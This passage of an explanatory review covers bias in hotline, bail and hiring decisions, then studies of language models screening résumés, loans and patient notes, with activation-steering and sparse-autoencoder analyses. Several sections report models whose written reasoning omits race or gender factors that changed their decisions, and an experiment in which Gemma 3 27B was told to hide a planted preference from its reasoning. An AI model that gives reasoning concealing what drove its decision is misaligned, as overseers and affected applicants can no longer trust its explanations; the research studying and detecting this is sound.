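| Almost always no | High risk | No outcomes to learn from | Unsuitable label |
| Sometimes yes, sometimes no | High risk | Unrecorded information | Unrecorded information and unsuitable label |
| Almost always yes | Low risk | Unsuitable label | Unsuitable label |
| Sometimes yes, sometimes no | Low risk | Unrecorded information and unsuitable label | Unrecorded information |

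If workers almost never investigate a certain type of call, the outcome model has few or no examples of it and has to extrapolate from other calls. The same must be true for defendants whom judges almost always detain, although the original table lists an unsuitable label as the only problem in the judges' case.

Unrecorded information can make workers look careless. Suppose 100 calls have identical records, and the workers investigate the 40 in which the caller described an injury. If 36 of those 40 children are later removed from home, the outcome model gives all 100 calls a risk of 90%. The workers then seem to have ignored 60 children in serious danger, although most of those children may have been safe.

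The label is unsuitable if it leaves out something the workers are right to consider. Many children at risk need help but don't need to be removed from home, so a worker may correctly investigate a call that never leads to removal. An investigation can also change the outcome. If a worker's visit makes a child safer and the child stays at home, the record looks the same as if there had been no risk.

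For every row in the table, the alternative explanation is that the humans made mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that nobody can distinguish these possibilities from records of decisions and outcomes alone. A case's position in the table does show what someone would have to assume to trust either model. When the two models agree, the outcomes support the human decisions, but the outcome model then adds nothing beyond what copying the humans would provide.

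### Estimating whether another worker would agree

If every worker would make the same decision about a call, that decision may reflect expertise. The county cannot check this directly, because only one worker handles each call. It also cannot compare workers as if calls were randomly assigned, because different kinds of calls come in at night and at weekends. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore used influence functions to estimate how much workers would agree.

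They first trained a decision model on all workers' past decisions and kept the calls where it gave the actual decision a probability above 95%. Such a high probability suggests that workers agree on calls of this kind and that unrecorded information rarely changes their decisions. But if one night-shift worker handles nearly all calls of some type and always rejects them, the model will also give those rejections a high probability, whether or not other workers would agree.

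To detect this, they estimated how each prediction would move if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. Retraining the model for every worker would be slow, so they used an approximation:

influence of worker h on call x = −(1/n) × ∇P(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × Σ ∇Lᵢ

The sum runs over the n calls that worker h handled. Each ∇Lᵢ is the direction of change in the model's weights that would increase its error on one of those calls fastest, so the minus sign reverses the sum to point towards a better fit to that worker's decisions. H⁻¹ converts this direction into a change in the weights, given how tightly all the other data constrain them. ∇P(x) then converts that change into a change in the prediction for call x. Dividing by n stops workers from seeming influential just because they took many calls.

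The influences of all the workers then have to pass two checks. One measures how widely influence is spread. It ranks the workers from most to least influential, ignoring signs, and calculates

centre of mass = Σ (rank × influence) / Σ influence

If ten workers each have an influence of 0.01, the centre of mass is 5.5. If one has 0.20 and the other nine have 0.01, it falls to about 2.6. On the hotline data the centre of mass had to be above 4, so a prediction that depended mainly on one worker would fail. The second check requires at least 80% of the total influence to push towards the predicted decision. If three of ten equally influential workers pushed the other way, the share would be 70% and the call would fail. A call also counts as consistent if no worker's influence on it exceeds 0.002, which is treated as negligible, because then no reweighting would change the prediction.

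The method can only suggest that workers agree. When the model predicts a decision poorly, workers may disagree, or they may all be using the same unrecorded information, so De-Arteaga and colleagues draw no conclusion about those calls. No two workers in the data assessed the same call, so nobody could check the estimates of agreement against real second opinions.

The researchers tested the method in simulations based on emergency-room records, where they decided which patients needed priority and how 20 imaginary experts behaved. In one simulation, a single expert saw 95% of the women and turned them all away. As long as the checks were reasonably strict, the method ignored this expert, and a model that used its results had an AUC of about 0.80 for identifying patients who needed priority. When the researchers almost entirely dropped the requirement that experts push in the same direction,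 the AUC fell to 0.60.

In another simulation, all 20 experts turned every woman away. The method treated this as agreement, and the AUC was again 0.60, compared with 0.80 for a model trained only on outcomes. The method cannot distinguish shared prejudice from shared expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether adding the experts' decisions shifts selection rates between groups. The shift was much larger in this simulation than in the others, though correcting a bad label can also cause a shift.

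### Results on the hotline calls

The real data covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk score, and included over 800 pieces of information about each family. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one model on the workers' decisions and another on whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. They also trained a combined model, using the workers' decisions for calls on which workers seemed to agree and the recorded outcomes for all other calls.

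The county had also recorded whether the social worker substantiated the report and whether the family was offered services, and none of the models were trained on either outcome. Among investigated calls, those that the decision model ranked highest were substantiated or led to services considerably more often than the removal model's top-ranked calls, while the removal model was much better at predicting removals. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from using removal as the label, because workers were responding to kinds of risk that removals don't capture. This is the same type of problem as predicting medical spending instead of illness.

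The combined model was nearly as good as the removal model at predicting removals and clearly better at finding calls that were substantiated or led to services. Neural networks and logistic regression gave similar results. However, all these comparisons cover only calls that workers chose to investigate, so they cannot show whether the workers were right to reject the others. Social workers also decide which calls are substantiated or lead to services, and they may share the hotline workers' beliefs about which families are a risk.

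Calls involving at least one Black child made up 40% of all calls, but 52% of the highest-ranked quarter under the decision model, 49% under the removal model and 50% under the combined model. The combined model therefore didn't much change the racial make-up of high-scoring calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that learning from the workers neither adds to racial bias nor reduces it. We can't tell from these figures whether any of the three rankings is fair, because nobody has measured the true risk in each group.

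### When judges disagree with one another

A model trained on the pooled decisions of many judges describes an average judge, who may not resemble any of them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modelled each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, separately. It used 22,361 bail hearings from 2020 to 2025 in which the magistrate could release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. Magistrates did so in 17.5% of the hearings.

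The models were small decision trees based on factors such as age and earlier warrants. Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so the researchers generated every tree that fit each magistrate's decisions well. If all of a magistrate's trees fail to predict a decision, that decision doesn't fit any simple rule the magistrate might have been following. This was true of between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

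The researchers then read the hearing records and police forms for a sample of these cases. All of them involved errors in the data, charges outside the county that the data did not include, or particular circumstances that the magistrate had mentioned. An auditor who had only the data could easily have mistaken these decisions for arbitrary ones. Some of the trees also had an odd rule that favoured releasing people whom the immigration authorities wanted to hold. The records showed that the magistrates expected those authorities to deal with the defendant.

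With the unexplained cases removed, decision trees with at most five questions in a row matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because removing the cases that the trees got wrong raises their accuracy, and a rule that always refused a personal bond would have matched the magistrates' decisions in 82.5% of all cases.

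The evidence that magistrates followed different rules is stronger. A decision tree fitted to one magistrate's decisions predicted another's much less accurately. The researchers estimate that two of the magistrates would disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Among matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Unrecorded details would lower both figures, so such details cannot easily explain the gap. The 55% is probably not typical of all hearings, because the matched cases seem to have been unusually contentious. Even two magistrates who each granted bond at random in 17.5% of cases would agree 71% of the time.

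Courts that want more consistent decisions could give judges an algorithm's advice or help them review their own decisions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared these approaches in their experiment on apartment prices. Advice from an algorithm improved accuracy and agreement more than reviewing conflicting pairs of estimates did. But training the algorithm required the true prices, while choosing the pairs required only other people's opinions about which apartment was worth more. Telling participants that their ranking of a pair conflicted with the majority's made no significant difference.

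A court could choose pairs of past cases in the same way without knowing what detained defendants would have done, although nobody in the study tested this with judges. The method would move judges towards the majority's view, so if most of them were too harsh on young defendants, the others would become harsher too.

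## Résumé screening: the reasons language models give and the factors that change their decisions

In Harris County, hearing records explained bail decisions that had looked arbitrary in the data. A language model that screens résumés can produce a similar record for every candidate by writing out its chain of thought. An employer might hope to learn from it whether a candidate's race or sex affected the decision. Researchers have checked this with paired tests, in which two versions of a résumé differ only in the candidate's apparent race or sex. When the decision changed, they looked for a mention of that difference in the reasoning.

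### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks ran paired tests on 111 real résumés for information technology jobs in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (June 2025). The versions of each résumé differed only in the name, email address and pronouns, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fair hiring.

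With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the last three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

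Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those passages were not the main cause.

Part of the growth in the gap may come from stricter selection. The four openly available models in the study accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with simple prompts and 40% to 83% with realistic ones. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. If its assessments follow a bell curve and a name shifts them by a fixed amount, a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would grow to about 4 points at 40%. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details probably also increased the name's effect.

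Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of either in the reasoning from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt had asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room for a full account.

Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, was a better test. With a prompt that described over 200 applicants competing for 20 interviews, it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the model's decision, but its reasoning did not cite race or gender in any of these cases.

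One of the 63 described an IT specialist with about 20 years' experience, mostly in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, the candidate got an interview, and under the name Todd Baker, he did not. Both chains of thought listed the same weaknesses, a government background and an unpolished résumé. For Williams, the conclusion was that the skills would transfer to a private company. For Baker, it was that the weaknesses might keep him out of the top tier. (This pair changed race and gender together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.)

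### Moving activations to the midpoint

Since instructions against bias had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations. They started with short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and recorded the activations while a model processed versions about White people and versions about Black people. They averaged each set, which gives two lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋. The scaled difference between the averages is a direction:

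u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, rescaled to have length 1

Here σ is the amount by which each number normally varies. Dividing by it stops the numbers that vary most from dominating the direction. The position of any activation v along the direction is v·u, which multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The midpoint between the two groups is

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

and the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

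new v = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, which vary equally. They average (4, 6) for White people and (1, 2) for Black people. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average positions along u are 7.2 and 2.2, and the midpoint is 4.7. An activation of (5, 3) has a position of 5.4, which is 0.7 above the midpoint. Subtracting 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (4.58, 2.44), which is at the midpoint. The edit changes the activation only along u.

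The researchers did this for race and for gender, at every word and in every layer. The simpler method of setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In the two-number example, zero is well outside the range between the two groups, so such activations may have been rare in training.

With the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios rather than résumés. Changing only these directions, while keeping the résumés and prompts the same, removed most of the difference, so the name must have affected the decision largely through these directions.

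The table shows the share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts and the loss in general ability, measured by a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
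| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias cannot fully explain why Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to that correction. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more White candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add at most another 6. The edit must also have made this model more lenient for some other reason. It removes whatever else a model encodes along the same direction, and some of that may be relevant to the job.

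An employer also needs access to a model's activations to use this remedy. Karvonen and Marks could apply it to the four models in the table but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

Removing names from résumés did not prevent a racial gap when a candidate's college could signal race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are not Black (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this test and another about selective hiring at General Motors, racial gaps reached 7.6 points.

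Race is a likelier explanation for the gap than prestige or region, which a college's name also suggests, because the same edit sharply reduced the gap and its directions came from texts unrelated to these colleges.

### Searching for factors nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance which factors to test, and they chose race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. Its program sorts a task's applications into ten clusters of similar content and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and, without seeing the tested model's answers, proposes factors that might sway a biased reader. For a loan application, it might propose a formal tone.

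A second language model then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks whether the versions differ in any other way. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

The tested model decides on both versions, and the program applies McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two decisions differ. One common form of the test is

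χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs where only the first version succeeds, and c is the number where only the second does. Suppose a model decides on 1,000 loan applications, each written in a formal and a casual version. It makes the same decision on both versions in 940 pairs, approves only the formal version in 40 (b), and approves only the casual version in 20 (c). The result is 19²/60, or 6.0. If tone made no difference, chance would produce a result above 3.8 about one time in 20, so 6.0 would normally count as significant.

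But testing 50 factors at that standard would be expected to produce two or three false discoveries. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the result has to exceed 10.8, so 6.0 fails. A split of 45 to 15 would give 29²/60, or 14.0, and the factor would pass. The approval rate for formal applications would then be 3 percentage points higher.

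To reduce computation, the program starts with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early if the evidence is already very strong or if a factor has almost no chance of becoming significant.

Finally, another language model reads the reasoning for the pairs with different decisions. The program reports a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those pairs, or 18 of the 60 in the example. Reasoning that calls a fact irrelevant counts as citing it, but reasoning that only repeats the fact from the application does not. The program also discards any factor that appears as a reason in more than 30% of the model's answers to the original applications. In the examples that the paper describes in detail, the reasoning cited the factor in only 1% to 12% of pairs, well below the 30% limit.

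### Results for seven models and three tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The table shows how many of the seven were influenced by each kind of factor without mentioning it.

| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish (1) |
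| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal writing (2), religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities. For hiring, this agrees with Karvonen and Marks, but the two studies use the same résumés, so they are not fully independent.

Formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, an effect that an investigator working from a list of protected attributes would have missed. In one pair of applications, the applicant had a good credit score and wanted $73,937 for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casually written version and called the purpose of the loan a red flag. It approved the formal version because the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. Writing style and fluency in English may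 be proxies for education or national origin, so a lender would have reason to investigate further.

A third of the effects have confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. The intervals are wider than they need to be because they are calculated as if the two versions came from unrelated applicants. This ignores the pairing that makes McNemar's test sensitive.

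The race effects in hiring call for more caution. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, four factors that the search had flagged raised acceptance by 1.6 points on average, while five that it had not flagged raised it by 2.0. Some of those five were real qualifications, such as skill with equipment, but one was a more professional email address. Rewriting a résumé to add a factor may therefore slightly raise acceptance by itself. This cannot explain the gender effects, because women did better even when the added factor was being male. But for every race-related factor in the hiring task, the Black-sounding version was the one with the factor added, so rewriting may account for some of the 2.7 to 5.1 points.

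Grok 4.1 Fast's answers disclosed the most. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok's answers to the original applications, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Some of Grok's answers, for example, included a comment that a name suggested a minority background. The search found no unmentioned factors for Grok in university admissions.

That does not make Grok's reasoning an accurate account of its decisions. In admissions, it sometimes listed an applicant's background as an advantage, and in lending, it noted the background and then called it irrelevant. Both count as mentions, so the search would discard a factor that affected Grok's decisions even if Grok called it irrelevant. Frequent disclosure was also not the main reason Grok had so few unmentioned factors. Of the 30 factors that the search flagged in other models, it did not report 27 for Grok. The effect was not significant for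 17 of these, and Grok mentioned the other 10.

### Gaps by release date

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports an audit of fourteen models in June 2026. Its design follows a field experiment in which large US employers called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. The researchers tested each model on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. They asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, and switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 model. These are the gaps in percentage points for ten of the models. Positive numbers favour White candidates or men.

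| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
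| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gaps of 0.35 points or less in this table could be due to chance. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White candidates, and none of the twelve that Gao and colleagues also tested for gender significantly favoured men.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, followed by a move towards neutrality as training methods matured. The evidence for the reversal comes from a single 2023 model. The move towards neutrality fits OpenAI's models but not the whole group, since the newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. Two models released in July 2024 differ by 2.4 points, so release date is a poor predictor of any particular model's gap.

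The prompt can affect the racial gap more than the date does. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of only 0.37 points in this audit, but a preview version had a gap of 6 to 9 points when Karvonen and Marks included Meta's company description in the prompt. Stricter selection is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because Gemini accepted only 40% of candidates even in the audit.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (May 2026) traces such gaps to alignment, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It also found that models favoured women and Black candidates, but they disadvantaged disabled candidates. Alignment had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds. A model that seems to favour disadvantaged groups in a test of race and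 gender may therefore disadvantage a group that the test leaves out.

Finding no gap in a paired test also gives only limited reassurance. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, August 2026) reported that race, gender and social class affected several models' internal representations of a person's competence even where the outputs showed no gap. Steering those representations changed the models' behaviour in a hiring task. This could explain why gaps that are absent with one prompt appear with another, though neither study tested that link directly.

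Employers write their own prompts and choose their own settings, so these audits cannot show how any particular company's software treats applicants. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, job applicants allege in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed nationwide classes and to break up a group of over 15,000 people suing over age. Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of that group. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

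### Does omission prove concealment?

If a factor changes a model's decisions but doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning is not a reliable check on those decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that this is true whether or not the omission is deliberate. To show that the model concealed the factor, though, researchers would need evidence that the model had information about the factor's influence and withheld it.

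Reasoning that leaves out race may sometimes be correct about an individual pair. In the June 2026 audit, changing the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in 2,803 pairs, but 1,421 of these favoured the Black candidate and 1,382 the White one, so the model was sensitive to names without favouring either race. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, favoured the White candidate in 1,460 pairs and the Black one in 2,183. Arcuschin and colleagues also took only one answer per version, at a setting that adds some randomness, so some pairs would have differed even without a change in the application. These random differences roughly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but someone reading a single chain of thought cannot distinguish them from those caused by the name.

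A name can also influence a decision by changing the weight of other facts. In one of the loan pairs, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, reasoning that the income might be a sign of fraud, but approved him when it described him as African American, reasoning that the income was strong. Doubt about the income may really have led to the rejection, but the reasoning didn't explain why the doubt arose in only one version, and the model may have had no usable information about that. Similarly, the judges in Mecklenburg County may have reacted to defendants' grooming without being aware of it.

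The instructions against bias may also explain some of the omissions. A prompt that forbids using race could lead a model not to mention race, whether or not it affects the decision. But such instructions cannot explain every omission, because Arcuschin and colleagues' prompt for university admissions contained none, and several models still left out race and gender.

Models can conceal a factor when told to. To test their search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The search flagged 34 of 40 such hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly, which is good evidence that the search works. However, it cannot distinguish deliberate concealment from ordinary omission, because both produce the same result.

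Evidence from inside the models is only suggestive. Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to look for features related to race and gender while models wrote out their reasoning. These features were easier to find by working back from a late layer of the network than from the final answer, which might mean the models suppressed them. Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion because they had studied few models and could have analysed the data in many other ways. Finding a feature that represents race would also not show that information about race changed the model's decision.

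The planted preferences could provide a better test. Researchers could train two copies of a model to have the same preference, tell only one to hide it, and find the direction that separates their activations. If an ordinary model's activations lay toward the hiding copy's side when it left race out of its reasons, this would be evidence of concealment. Otherwise, the omission would more likely reflect an influence that the model could not report.

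## Mortgages and patient notes: how language models represent race

Race may affect a model's decision even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Two studies looked for evidence of this in models' activations, one using mortgage applications and the other hospital notes. In both, researchers changed a model's decisions by strengthening an internal signal related to race. It is harder to establish whether that signal affects decisions when nobody strengthens it.

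### Equal approvals, different activations

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), from the Bank of England, used 1,500 invented mortgage applications, each written in two versions, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. Both versions had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. The main results, from May 2026, are for Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model, which had to answer A to approve an application or B to deny it.

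Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions on the two versions of an application differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name. With so few differing pairs, the true gap for applications like these is unlikely to exceed about 0.7 percentage points. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model was using the financial details.

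A language model processes text in a series of layers, 48 in this case, and each layer adds to the activations from the one before. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the activations at the last token, the piece of text after which the model gives its answer. At each layer l, they subtracted the White version's activations from the Black version's and averaged over all pairs:

μˡ = average of (h_Black − h_White)

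This is the same kind of difference between averages as in the résumé study. Its length rose from close to 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it just before answering.

The difference grew from layer 24 to its peak at layer 46, but it grew roughly in proportion to the activations themselves. It was about 1% of their size at both layers.

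The fall at the end is weak evidence of suppression. Language models usually rescale their activations just before producing an answer, which alone could shrink the difference. The angle between the two versions' activations, which does not depend on scale, grew slightly in the last layer, meaning the versions became less alike.

### Steering the mortgage decisions

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of it to the activations of individual applications:

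new h = h + d × α × μˡ

Here h is the list of activations for one application at layer l. The direction d is +1 to push h towards the Black names' average and −1 to push it towards the White names' average. The strength α is the number they multiplied the average difference by before adding it to h. A strength of 1 would match the usual effect of changing the name, but they used strengths from 5 to 40.

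Suppose an application's activations are (100, 50) and the average difference is (1, −0.5), which is 1% as long. Adding the difference at a strength of 1 changes the activations to (101, 49.5). Adding it at a strength of 40 changes them to (140, 30), a shift 40% as long as the original activations.

The steering test used 100 of the pairs. Without steering, Gemma approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. The table shows the four conditions.

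| Name | Original decision | Pushed towards | Decisions reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | Approve | Black | Almost all, at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black | Approve | White | Few |
| White | Deny | Black | Few |
| Black | Deny | White | Few |

Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as an asymmetric hidden bias, because only one of the four conditions reversed many decisions. But an equally strong effect in both directions could produce the same table. Suppose that pushing towards Black names lowers every application's approval score by 3 points and pushing towards White names raises it by 3. Approved applications are 2 points above the cut-off, and denied ones are 6 points below it. Pushing towards Black names then reverses every approval, but pushing towards White names raises denied applications by too little to get them approved. The other two conditions move applications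 further from the cut-off, so they change no decisions. Reporting how far the scores moved, instead of how many decisions changed, would show whether the effect is one-sided.

Qwen2.5 14B also had no gap in approvals, but its pattern was the opposite of Gemma's. Steering was most effective at reversing decisions about applicants with Black names, and it worked in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model was no longer properly answering the question. An auditor could not use results from one model to predict which group's decisions steering would change in another.

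**Moving a late signal to a middle layer.** In Gemma, the difference was longest in the late layers, where steering hardly worked. To find out whether this late difference was noise or a signal that no longer influences the answer at that stage, Tripathy and Buckmann took the average differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where steering was effective. The difference from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late layers contain a signal relevant to the decision.

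This test favours the late layers, because it multiplies differences of unequal length by the same strength. At a strength of 10, a difference of length 1,200 adds 12,000. If layer 24's own difference had a length of 100, it would add only 1,000. The late signal may have reversed more decisions just because the amount added was larger.

The same problem affects the study's placebo test, which used differences between names from the same racial group. These differences reversed far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller. A better placebo would push the activations equally far in a random direction. If that also turned approvals into denials, we could learn little about race from the reversals.

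### A feature for race in hospital notes

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of race in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder rewrote the activations of a middle layer as about 16,000 features. The researchers ran the models on discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or White, with a penalty on the weights to limit the number of features it used.

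In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to "African American". The texts that activated it most included mentions of preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. But the feature also responded to incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in GPT-OSS 20B.

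Existing descriptions of the features did not always fit clinical text. A public database described one feature as concerning vehicle maintenance, but in hospital notes it responded to mentions of replacement heart valves. Another, described as concerning highway development, responded to mentions of blood flow and words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new descriptions based on clinical text.

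Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, yet the one feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. Whether the feature needed indirect clues to do this depends on how many patients were Black. If every mention of race was in a Black patient's note, a feature that responded only to those mentions would reach an AUC of 0.54 if half the patients were Black and 0.72 if a tenth were. The words that activated the feature are therefore better evidence of indirect associations than the AUC is.

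**Predictions of belligerence.** Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened the feature while the models processed 500 short accounts of hospital stays. The models had to give the patient's race, predict whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain the prediction. With the feature strengthened, the 2B model identified every patient as Black, and the 9B model did so for 78%. The share of patients classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 points in the 9B model.

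These numbers are closer to the feature's maximum effect than to its usual effect. The researchers chose the strength by trying a range of values on 100 other accounts and dividing the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours strengths that produce many predictions of belligerence. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect, because they found no suitable feature in the middle layers and used one from a later layer.

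It is also unclear how much of the effect came from race. The feature responds to gunshot wounds and trouble with the police as well as to "African American", so strengthening it may suggest violence directly. A simple check would be to write "African-American" into the accounts, without steering, and see how much the predictions rise.

None of the models' explanations for the steered predictions mentioned race. In one case, the 2B model first answered no, with the explanation that nothing in the account suggested a risk. After steering, it answered yes, and its explanation listed stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. This agrees with the résumé results, but the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the explanation could not have guided the answer. An explanation written first might have been more informative.

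### Removing the feature

If the feature causes biased answers, setting it to zero should make them less biased. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients. They asked the models for 500 short descriptions of a patient with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared setting the feature to zero with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Share Black, no change | With instruction | With feature removed |
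| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature reduced the shares more than the instruction did. The study treats a lower share as better, which is reasonable when 99% of a model's fibroid patients are Black. But some of these conditions are more common among Black patients, so the right share is not obvious.

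The researchers then took real accounts of hospital stays and added the word "African-American" or its White equivalent. The models judged from each account whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In a separate task, they decided whether to give pain medication to patients who needed it. The researchers measured the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". In the table, a positive gap means the model leaned more towards "yes" for Black patients.

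| Task | Model | Gap before | Change after removing race features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | +0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | +0.51 | −0.05 |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 2B | +0.17 | None |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 9B | −0.20 | None |

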